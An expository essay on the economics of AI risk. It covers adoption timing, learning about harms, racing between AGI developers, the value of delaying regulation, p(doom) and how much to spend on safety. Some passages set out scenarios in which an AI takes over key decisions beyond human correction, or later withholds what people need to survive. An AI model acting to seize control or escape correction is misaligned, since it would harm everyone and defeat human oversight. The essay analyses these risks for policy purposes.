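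Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let $\mu$ be the probability that one is, and let $\lambda$ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Every quiet year makes a disaster less likely, so the probability falls according to

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

If $\mu$ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, $\mu$ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

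A sector should adopt the technology when this year's extra output is greater than the expected cost of getting stuck with it. In symbols, the condition is

$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

$Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the productivity of the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. $\alpha$ reflects how well the new technology suits the sector. The left side is then the extra output. $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back, so $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back.

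The bracketed term is what a trapped sector loses. The sector permanently gives up the old technology's output, and the new technology does $\delta Q_N$ of harm a year, which is at least as large as the output it produces. The least dangerous sectors should adopt the new technology first and the most dangerous last.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with an old technology that improves by 2% a year, a 4% discount rate, and a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck. The harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old and new technologies start out equally productive. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The table, calculated with their formula, shows when adoption should start and how it should proceed.

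| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt after | Half have adopted after | All have adopted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 35 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 48 years | 59 years |

The faster technology should arrive sooner, because it takes less time to become clearly better than the old one, but it should spread more slowly, because the harm grows with its capabilities. Suppose the harm in a trapped sector is twice the output. With a 4% discount rate and 2.6% growth, the excess of harm over output has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71 years of current output. At 3.8% growth, it is 500 years. Adopting a year earlier gains only that year's extra output, which is small by comparison.

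The effect is this large because the growth rate is very close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the formula would give full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, which reverses the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth slows adoption after some critical date, but this slowing may take decades to make much difference. I would therefore put more weight on their reason for caution than on the figures of 40 and 60 years.

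That reason depends on harm being proportional to capability. This is plausible for disinformation, since a more persuasive system does more damage when misused, but less plausible for harms with a natural limit. If a system could at worst ruin one year's school examinations, making it ten times as productive elsewhere would make that risk easier to accept. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

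Companies may adopt the technology too early even if the model is right, because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media companies, so a dangerous sector might be one of the first to adopt. A tax that varied by sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each sector's dangers. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors decide when to adopt and bar high-risk ones from adopting until a fixed date.

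### Learning by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how widely the technology is used. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

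Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 each year, but if it is harmful it also does damage of 4, and next year counts 0.9 times as much as this year. A planner who could never learn would adopt AI only if the probability of harm, $\mu$, was below 25%. If one year of full use reveals the truth and people can then stop, adopting AI everywhere is worth

$$1-4\mu+0.9(1-\mu)$$

This is positive if $\mu$ is below about 39%. A planner who thought the chance of harm was 35% should therefore adopt AI everywhere to find out whether it is harmful, even though they expect a loss in the first year.

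The next table compares Gans's results with what the same planner would do without any chance to learn. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI without that chance, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists don't change |

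Under the same assumption, a hospital trial's chance of exposing a harmful system equals the share of hospitals that take part. A trial in a tenth of them is then worth only 6.8, less than half as much as deploying everywhere. The best plan is to start with three-quarters of hospitals, which is worth 15.25. Whether to start small therefore depends on how much a small trial can reveal, which will differ from one danger to another.

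Gans thinks lab learning works well for products that behave the same way in use as in tests, such as drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making essays harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn. A short study would find only the discouragement. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a test but do damage once everyone uses it.

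AI companies' own tests can cause real harm as well as reveal dangers, as the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in did. If a laboratory can't contain the system it is testing, it has to include some of the harms it would expect from deployment when it assesses the risks of research.

Gans adds that people can change course only if another course is available. If every company builds AI in the same way, a regulator that discovers a harm may find no workable alternative. He cites nuclear power, where military needs determined which reactor designs survived, at the expense of designs that might have been safer or more efficient. He recommends that governments fund research into several approaches to AI, including ones the market has neglected. This would raise option value without delaying anything.

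### Whether a delay can be undone

A government that waits can still deploy its hospital system later, but some of the £10bn lost in the first year may represent patients who would have lived. Their deaths are permanent, so an analyst should include their full value in the cost of waiting. If that raised the first year's benefits above £20bn, deploying now would be better than waiting for perfect research. Bostrom's optimal delays depend on the same trade-off between lives lost while waiting and risk avoided.

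A temporary ban may also become permanent. Suppose the government needs a law to enforce the one-year wait, and there is a probability $k$ that parliament never repeals it, even if the system proves safe. Waiting is then worth $24(1-k)$, which is less than 14 if $k$ is above 42%. An expiry date in the law would help, since parliament would have to act to keep the ban rather than to end it.

A government that waits can lose the choice if a rival deploys first. Suppose there is a probability $r$ that a foreign company deploys the same system during the wait, keeps all the benefits, and exposes the country to all the possible harm. Waiting is then worth $24(1-r)-20r$, so the government should wait only if $r$ is below about 23%.

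Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a harsher version of this problem. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. If it is safe, which has probability $\pi$, it is worth $V$. If it isn't, both rivals suffer a loss of $D$, whichever of them deployed it. The leader pays a cost $I$, and the follower gets a share $S$ of the prize. Their payoffs are

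$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, appears in both, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

and the size of the disaster makes no difference. If $V$ is 200, $\pi$ is 80%, $D$ is 1,000, $I$ is 40 and the winner takes everything, the leader expects to lose 80. But the follower expects to lose 200, so both rivals race to deploy something that each expects to be worse than if nobody deployed it.

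With these figures, a rival would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 50, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 300. Tan calls the range from 50 to 300 the "suicide region". Doubling $D$ widens it to between 50 and 550. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would require a prize of 550 even with the original $D$.

The race gets worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. If the leader thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, it expects to lose 300 by following instead of 200. The difference grows with $D$, so a developer that is very worried about disaster and very confident in its own methods has the strongest reason to hurry.

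The follower's payoff holds only if the other side is certain to deploy, and the conclusion depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that if one rival waits, the other deploys with probability $r$, and that if neither deploys, nobody gains or loses. Waiting then loses $200r$ on average, so it is better than leading if $r$ is below 40%. If the disaster is twice as bad, waiting is better if $r$ is below 70%. A larger disaster therefore does deter both sides, provided each thinks the other might hold back.

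Tan compares his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. But rivals may still be able to influence each other after a race has started. OpenAI began its 11-day training pause without a guarantee that its competitors would do the same. A pause that short is weak evidence about what a company would do with a decisive lead at stake, but it counts somewhat against the idea that nobody can slow a race.

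Tan's model also compares payoffs at a single moment and doesn't put a value on waiting for more safety research, so it is most useful for identifying what could restore the option to wait. Sharing the prize would help. In the example above, a follower guaranteed about 45% of it would no longer have a reason to deploy before the planner would. Inspections could slow the race while one side was far behind, but might speed it up once they showed that side was close.

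A developer could also post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. Removing the suicide region entirely would require a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster, which nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage reckless deployment, and that deposits work best for severe but survivable disasters. He wants the developer to pay in advance because nobody could collect the money after an extinction.

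### The case for holding back laws

Some writers use the value of waiting to argue for slowing AI, and others use it to argue for slowing AI regulation. Rinehart (2025) makes the second argument in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator that hasn't yet passed a rule holds a similar option. Passing the rule uses up the option, so the rule's immediate benefits have to exceed its immediate costs by more than the option's value.

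Rinehart thinks regulators can wait because they already have other tools. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. He accepts that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will face, which is one reason large companies often ask for federal laws. But he fears that badly written state laws would be worse than the uncertainty.

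This is the hospital example with the law in place of the AI system. The argument for waiting works if the law is hard to repeal, regulators will learn more by waiting, and any harm in the meantime is limited. It fails if the harm is irreversible. A government that waits to see whether criminals misuse a model can still restrict it if the model runs only on its developer's computers, but not if the developer has published the weights. Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection is useful only if someone can still act on what they find.

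An analyst should ask whether a law regulating an AI deployment would be harder to reverse than the deployment itself. A reporting rule that expires after three years is easy to drop, while a licensing system with its own agency, lawyers and consultants probably isn't.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare quickly to regulate later. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They make four assumptions.

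- AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it.
- Governments need years to build the staff and institutions for that oversight.

They differ from Rinehart on the last assumption. If a government needs three years to become able to regulate but will get only one year's warning, doing nothing now means losing the option to regulate in time.

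Winter and Bullock propose measures that they think would cost companies very little.

| Proposal | What it would let a government do later |
|---|---|
| Make developers publish safety plans, report sensitive details to an agency and, later, accept audits | Notice dangerous abilities early |
| Protect employees who report serious risks, even when no company has broken a law | Hear about dangers that managers don't report |
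| Fund government and independent testing of new models | Check developers' claims |
| Set security standards for model weights | Delay a release before a foreign power has stolen the model |
| Let agencies update legal definitions | Keep rules aimed at the right systems |
| Hire experts and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists | Act quickly in an emergency |
| Keep state AI laws until federal law can replace them | Use or copy rules that already exist |

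California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, shows why flexible definitions matter. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the underlying system apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

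Repealing a mistaken law can be just as slow. Winter and Bullock opposed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, arguing that Congress, which passed only 27 bills in 2023, would struggle to reverse the ban or pass anything in its place. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Rinehart would also leave speculative risks to federal law, but he worries more about bad state laws than about having none.

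Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical because it would have governments spend almost any amount on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over, but that depends on how much it would help. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of working is worthwhile only if success would be worth more than $200 billion. This is less than 1% of a year's American output, so a programme that made a serious AI disaster much less likely could easily be worth that much, but one that produced slightly better reports might not.

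Suppose that in the hospital example, a year of government testing with today's staff would expose a harmful system only 40% of the time. Waiting would then be worth 12 and deploying now would be worth 14, so the government should deploy now. If better staff and information raised the figure to 80%, waiting would be worth 20. The extra capacity is therefore worth 6, the gain over deploying now. It would be worth nothing if ministers planned to deploy the system whatever the tests found.

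### Objections to building government capacity

Winter and Bullock accept the danger that a regulator with more power will look for reasons to use it, but they argue that most of their proposals gather information rather than restrict anything, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also concede that letting agencies change rules quickly leaves less room for public debate. But they argue that an unprepared government would be more likely to take drastic steps in an emergency, with even less debate.

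They take the risk of abuse more seriously. A government could use its control over AI to punish opponents or stay in power, and they cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use emergency powers against Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This might help, although a government determined to break the law could ignore the requirement.

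Another objection is that private standards could work better than government regulation. Winter and Bullock agree that companies know more than officials and can move faster. But a company under commercial pressure may ignore a voluntary standard, and only a government can compel it to comply. Even plans that rely on private regulators require a competent public office to license those regulators.

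Supporters of stricter rules object instead that the government may keep its options while everyone else loses theirs. A developer could report a dangerous ability on Monday and still publish the model on Tuesday. Winter and Bullock's best answer is an if-then rule, which Congress could pass now but would take effect only when a model showed a specified ability. Legislators would still have to choose that ability before knowing which danger was coming, and Winter and Bullock themselves think governments have been very bad at such predictions.

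## Deciding whether one number can represent the harms

A government that prepares for several AI dangers must divide its money among them, so it has to compare harms as different as a long blackout, a permanent dictatorship and extinction. An expected-value calculation requires one unit for all of them, and the choice of unit can determine which harm seems worst.

The next table compares four hypothetical disasters on four measures, assuming that 8 billion people each have 40 healthy years left, each life is worth $10 million, and humanity could last a billion years. The blackout kills a million people. The war kills half of humanity, and the survivors take 200 years to recover. The dictatorship never ends and halves the value of the future, but nobody dies or becomes poorer.

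| Disaster | Counts as doom? | Healthy life-years lost | Value of lives lost | Share of the future's value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | No | 40 million | $10 trillion | Almost none |
| War | No | 160 billion | $40,000 trillion | At most 0.00002% |
| Dictatorship | Usually | None | None | 50% |
| Extinction | Yes | 320 billion | $80,000 trillion | 100% |

Whether the war or the dictatorship is worse depends on how harm is measured. The war is half as bad as extinction if harm is measured in life-years or money, while the dictatorship counts as no loss. If harm is measured by how much of the future's value is lost, the dictatorship is half as bad as extinction and the war hardly matters.

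### The probability of doom

People often summarise the danger from AI as a probability of doom, or p(doom), which usually means the chance that humanity dies out this century. Some also include any permanent loss of human control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses this wider meaning and splits the probability into four steps.

Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability $p_1$. If it arrives, $p_2$ is the chance that it takes over the main decisions and people can no longer intervene. If it takes over, $p_3$ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If they don't conflict at first, $p_4$ is the chance that they do later and that nobody can correct them. The total is

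$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Nobody has asked experts to estimate the four steps separately, so Growiec and Prettner chose illustrative values. The next table shows the chance of each outcome, calculated from three of their sets of values.

| $p_1,\ p_2,\ p_3,\ p_4$ | No transformative AI | AI without a takeover | Takeover that goes well | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
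| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The rows give similar probabilities of doom but different outcomes otherwise. Growiec and Prettner expect only slightly faster growth without transformative AI, and growth of perhaps 20–30% a year after a takeover that goes well. Someone who accepted the last row would have much more to gain from building the technology than someone who accepted the first, though both would give almost the same p(doom).

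The figure also omits when the disaster happens. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, an AI provides for people until it discovers a technology that lets it stop producing something they need to survive. If the discovery took 80 years, most people alive at the takeover would have died of other causes. On a person-affecting view, this is far better than immediate extinction.

An estimate of p(doom) excludes recoverable harms. If an AI that runs the whole economy stops working and people manage to rebuild with whatever skills they have left, the disaster doesn't count toward p(doom), however many people starve. A law that prevented every AI-caused banking crisis would also leave p(doom) unchanged, unless such crises made an irreversible catastrophe more likely.

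The measure is still useful for someone who cares mostly about the distant future, since it focuses on permanent losses. But an analyst has to state which losses and which period it covers. Even within one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

### Life-years and the share of the future

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a health score, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Health services use QALYs to compare treatments. QALYs give proper weight to recoverable disasters, because people who die in them lose as many years as people who die in an extinction.

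Very different harms can have the same total in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). An AI-caused accident that killed 100,000 people, each with 40 healthy years left, would mean a loss of 4 million QALYs. So would a year of anxiety that lowered the health scores of 40 million people by 0.1. QALYs also leave out the loss of freedom, except where it damages health. Like Bostrom's life-year model, they give extinction no extra weight for being permanent.

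Measuring harm as the share of the future's value lost has the opposite weakness because, like the impersonal view, it gives recoverable harms almost no weight of their own. It also requires estimating how good the future would be under each outcome. Two people who agree on every fact about a dictatorship could put the loss at 10% and 90% because they disagree about how much freedom matters.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

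Money seems more practical as a single measure of harm, since governments already put prices on lives and output. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents a model, based on consumption and survival, of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a share $g$ and carries a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile until the value of life has risen to

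$$v(C)=\frac{u(C)}{C\,u'(C)}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $C$ is consumption per person, $u(C)$ is the wellbeing it brings and $u'(C)$ is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is $v(C)$. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6 today.

Suppose $g$ is 10% and $\delta$ is 1%. Society should then use AI until $v$ reaches 10. If $c$ is 1, $v$ rises very slowly as people get richer, so they have to become 55 times as rich before it reaches 10. This takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If $c$ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

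If $\delta$ is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all with either value of $c$, because $g/\delta$ is 5 and life is already worth more than that. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but when $c$ is 1, moving from the lower figure to the higher one changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

In Jones's fuller model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% yearly chance of dying. The table lists the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

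| $c$ | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves | Consumption becomes infinite and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When $c$ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, and even infinite consumption only brings people up to it. If $c$ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is therefore hardly better than fast growth. That limit doesn't apply to the gains from longer life. In the model, only the total chance of dying matters, whether from cancer or in an AI catastrophe.

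Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With $c$ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction counts as a larger loss. If the death rate halves, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because longer lives benefit every future generation and make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks this with a simpler example with a constant number of births. Doubling everyone's lifespan would double the total amount of life, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for it.

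Jones's model also counts the death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risks.

Growiec and Prettner add dangers that build up after a takeover. They find that if $c$ is above 1, society should pay a lot to remove the risk of extinction, and might do better to give up transformative AI if it can't remove the risk completely. The gains can outweigh the danger if wellbeing has no upper limit. They also warn that economists estimate $c$ from individuals' choices about money, and that nobody knows whether it describes how humanity should treat a risk to its existence. This seems a serious weakness in both models, since $c$ largely determines their results.

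The upper limit may not be fixed either. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, observe that the banker Nathan Rothschild died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth, because no cure existed yet. In their view, progress comes mainly from new and better goods, which can raise the limit.

By one estimate, American lifetime wellbeing has risen by a factor of five to seven since 1940, compared with about two by the usual method. The estimate is preliminary and very sensitive to interest rates, but the value of new inventions affects how much AI risk is acceptable. With $c$ at 2, Jones's figures put life today at 6 on a scale with a limit of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite wealth would be at most 14%. If AI also invented things that doubled the limit, the acceptable risk would be 57%.

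### How much to spend on safety

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. The paper begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person.

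That is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, half of which would remain however much people spent. Spending a full year's output would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He sets $c$ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

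| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, spending nothing would be best if the money were a fifth as effective.

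Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so these percentages depend on a guess about the most important quantity. The economist Danial Lashkari notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the US spends around 1% of output on limiting climate change, where the dangers and remedies are better understood. He also asks whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development, since many proposed safety measures would slow it. In a later talk, Jones concluded that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American output, was easy to justify. Justifying this smaller amount requires much less confidence in the model.

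### Why the value of a small risk misleads for large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as the extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs. Multiplying that value by larger risks soon gives impossible answers. If the value is $10 million, for example, the calculation implies that people would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, even if they could never raise that much.

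Jones's utility function with $c$ at 2 can show how far the usual method goes wrong. Suppose a person faces a single risk of death and can permanently change their yearly consumption. The next table compares the usual method's estimate with the most yearly consumption they would give up to avoid the risk and the least extra they would accept to take it.

| Risk of death | Value by the usual method | Most they would give up | Least extra they would accept |
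|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% of consumption | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | No amount is enough |

The usual method works well for a 1% risk. For a 10% risk, it overstates what people would pay to avoid it, because each additional dollar is harder to give up. It also greatly understates the compensation they would want for accepting the risk, and above about 14%, no amount of money would be enough.

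Jones's own approximation has the same problem because it treats each dollar as equally valuable. It gives safety spending of 40% of output in his main case, while the full calculation gives 15.8%. So someone who multiplies a large risk of extinction by $10 million a life will overestimate what people could afford to pay. They may also conclude that higher incomes would compensate people for a danger that no income could make up for.

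The method also adds up individual choices. A worker who accepts a dangerous job knows that if they die, their children and colleagues will probably live on. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Growiec and Prettner doubt that it is, and cite research suggesting that evolution should have made people more averse to a risk that threatens everyone at once than to an equal risk that each person faces separately.

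### Why large catastrophes don't add up

Even a government that knew exactly what people would pay to prevent each catastrophe would have to decide about them together. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why with an example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen later and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and later, and $c$ is 2.

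People would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes, so each prevention project passes an ordinary cost–benefit test. But total welfare is highest, at −4.62, if the government prevents only one, so that is what it should do. Welfare is −4.73 if it prevents both and −5 if it prevents neither. Paying for one project makes people poorer, so paying for the second hurts them more. They would give up 60% of consumption to prevent both, not the 80% found by adding the two values.

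Each catastrophe also affects how much people would give up to prevent the other. If only one existed, they would give up 33% to prevent it. With two, they would give up 40% to prevent that same one, because the other would make them poorer and each pound saved by prevention would then matter more.

Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. With $c$ at 2, the amounts people would give up to prevent each danger on its own add up to 46% of consumption, but they would give up only 34% to prevent all seven. The best plan is to prevent five and leave out earthquakes and climate catastrophe. With $c$ at 4, the best plan includes preventing climate catastrophe, because it is unlikely but very large, and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

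They call their estimates speculative, so their result isn't a serious case for ignoring earthquakes, but it is a good reason not to add Jones's 15.8% for AI to similar estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Tackling the most serious danger first doesn't always work either. In another of their examples, there are three catastrophes. If the government could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but if it can prevent more than one, it should prevent the other two and not the first.

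### The argument for a single scale

These problems come from particular units, so they don't show that a better single number is impossible. There is also a strong practical reason to want one, because without a common unit officials might never notice that they could save more lives by moving money between programs. Suppose a government spends $100 million for each life it saves through AI safety and $1 million for each life it saves on the roads. Moving $100 million from AI safety to roads would save a hundred lives and lose one.

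In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a more general argument about someone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions.

- Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If B is between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
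- Adding the same chance of some other outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one the person prefers.

They proved that such a person acts as if every outcome had a score on a single scale, and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score.

On the scale, a flourishing future scores 1 and extinction scores 0. A permanent dictatorship's score is the probability of flourishing at which a gamble between flourishing and extinction would be exactly as good as the dictatorship. If that probability is 30%, the dictatorship scores 0.3. A recoverable collapse might score 0.95 by the same method.

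Now compare two policies. Strict controls on AI carry a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship. Light controls carry a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a recoverable collapse. Otherwise humanity flourishes. The expected scores are

$$\text{Strict: }0.9+(0.1\times0.3)=0.93,\qquad \text{Light: }0.75+(0.2\times0.95)=0.94$$

Light controls are slightly better. This scale can include both permanent and recoverable harms, and it doesn't have to treat extinction as just 8 billion deaths. Someone who shares Parfit's view of the two wars can score extinction far lower than a war that kills 99% of people.

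But the theorem doesn't supply the scores. Someone who gives the dictatorship 0.5 would prefer strict controls, and the theorem can't show they are wrong. It also describes one person's preferences, so a government would still have to decide how to combine the scores of millions of people who disagree.

The condition that people can compare any two gambles is also doubtful. Suppose that one policy would cause a million early deaths by delaying medical AI, and another would permanently end private communication. A thoughtful person may be unable to say which is worse. If they considered the two equally bad, reducing the deaths by a thousand should make the first policy less bad than the second. If they are still unsure after that change, they don't consider the policies equal, and no single pair of scores describes their view.

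A defender of a single scale can reply that the person has to choose anyway, but a forced choice doesn't prove that the person had a preference. A better reply is that someone who can't rank the two policies might switch from the improved version of the medical delay to the loss of privacy, and later from the loss of privacy to the original delay. Each switch would seem acceptable, but together they would result in a thousand more deaths with no benefit in return. People can avoid this by remembering their earlier choices and sticking to them, which gives them some of the benefits of a single scale without having to claim that it measures a fact about value.

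### What a total leaves out

A total can also hide who gains and who loses. Jones notes that poor people may reasonably accept more risk than rich people, because extra income benefits them more. With $c$ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI raised consumption by 10% a year and carried a 2% yearly risk of extinction, only the poorer person would use it.

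A year of life would be worth about $50,000 to the poorer person and just over $1 million to the richer one. A government that added up what people would pay would give the richer person's life about 21 times the weight of the poorer person's. Using the same value for everyone avoids this, but that value no longer reflects what each person wants.

There are also different rules for combining wellbeing into one measure, and data can't show which is right. Growiec and Prettner describe what a very capable AI might do under each. If it maximised total wellbeing, it might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised the average, it might prefer far fewer people, and if it considered only the worst-off, it would redistribute until everyone was equal.

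Rights are also hard to represent with one number. Suppose a company could save 1,000 lives by secretly testing an AI doctor on patients, 100 of whom would die. The test would save more lives than it took, but most people would say the company may not run it without the patients' consent. An analyst could subtract a penalty for each violation, but violating one person's rights would still give a better total if it prevented two similar violations elsewhere. Yet an absolute right never to face a risk from others would forbid driving, so an analyst who treats rights as limits must still decide which risks are acceptable.

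Consent matters even more when the danger affects everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few politicians and company leaders will decide whether to deploy transformative AI, and suspect that they are unusually willing to take risks. If so, a total based on average preferences would not reflect the preferences of the people who decide, or of many who bear the risk.

Finally, a single expected value can make very poor evidence look precise. In Jones's simplest model with $c$ at 1, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and never to use it if the risk is 2%. Averaging the two risks to 1.5% gives about seven years, which is the wrong policy in both cases. Seven years may still be a sensible compromise, but a reader who saw only that number would not know how heavily it depends on the risk estimate.

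Lashkari suggests considering ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Under one version, a person calculates each action's expected value under every plausible set of probabilities, then chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. This would rule out the AI here. But the result depends on which probabilities count as plausible, and going without AI may also have an alarming worst case if other dangers threaten humanity.

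Gibson and Tang, who study how to assess AI regulation, think that standard cost–benefit analysis is difficult to apply when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm might be close to existential. One alternative they consider is breakeven analysis, which calculates how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost. If a rule costs $10 billion and the disaster it addresses would cost $5 trillion, the rule is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. Experts then only have to judge whether the actual reduction is above or below that threshold, which may be much easier than estimating the reduction itself.

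### Two policies with the same expected deaths

Suppose a government is choosing between two AI policies with the same benefits. The first would connect existing systems to hospitals and power grids everywhere, with a 10% chance of a crisis that kills 80 million people, after which society recovers. The second is a giant project to build one far more capable system, with a 0.1% chance that it kills all 8 billion people. Both policies have an expected death toll of 8 million.

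Let $W$ be the number of times worse extinction is than the deaths alone. If $W$ is 3, the expected loss from the giant project is equivalent to 24 million deaths, so wide use is better. But the crisis might also leave society more likely to die out later. If it raises the chance of extinction by $x$, the losses in millions of deaths are

$$\text{Wide use: }8+800\,xW,\qquad \text{Giant project: }8W$$

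They are equal when

$$x=1\%\times\left(1-\frac1W\right)$$

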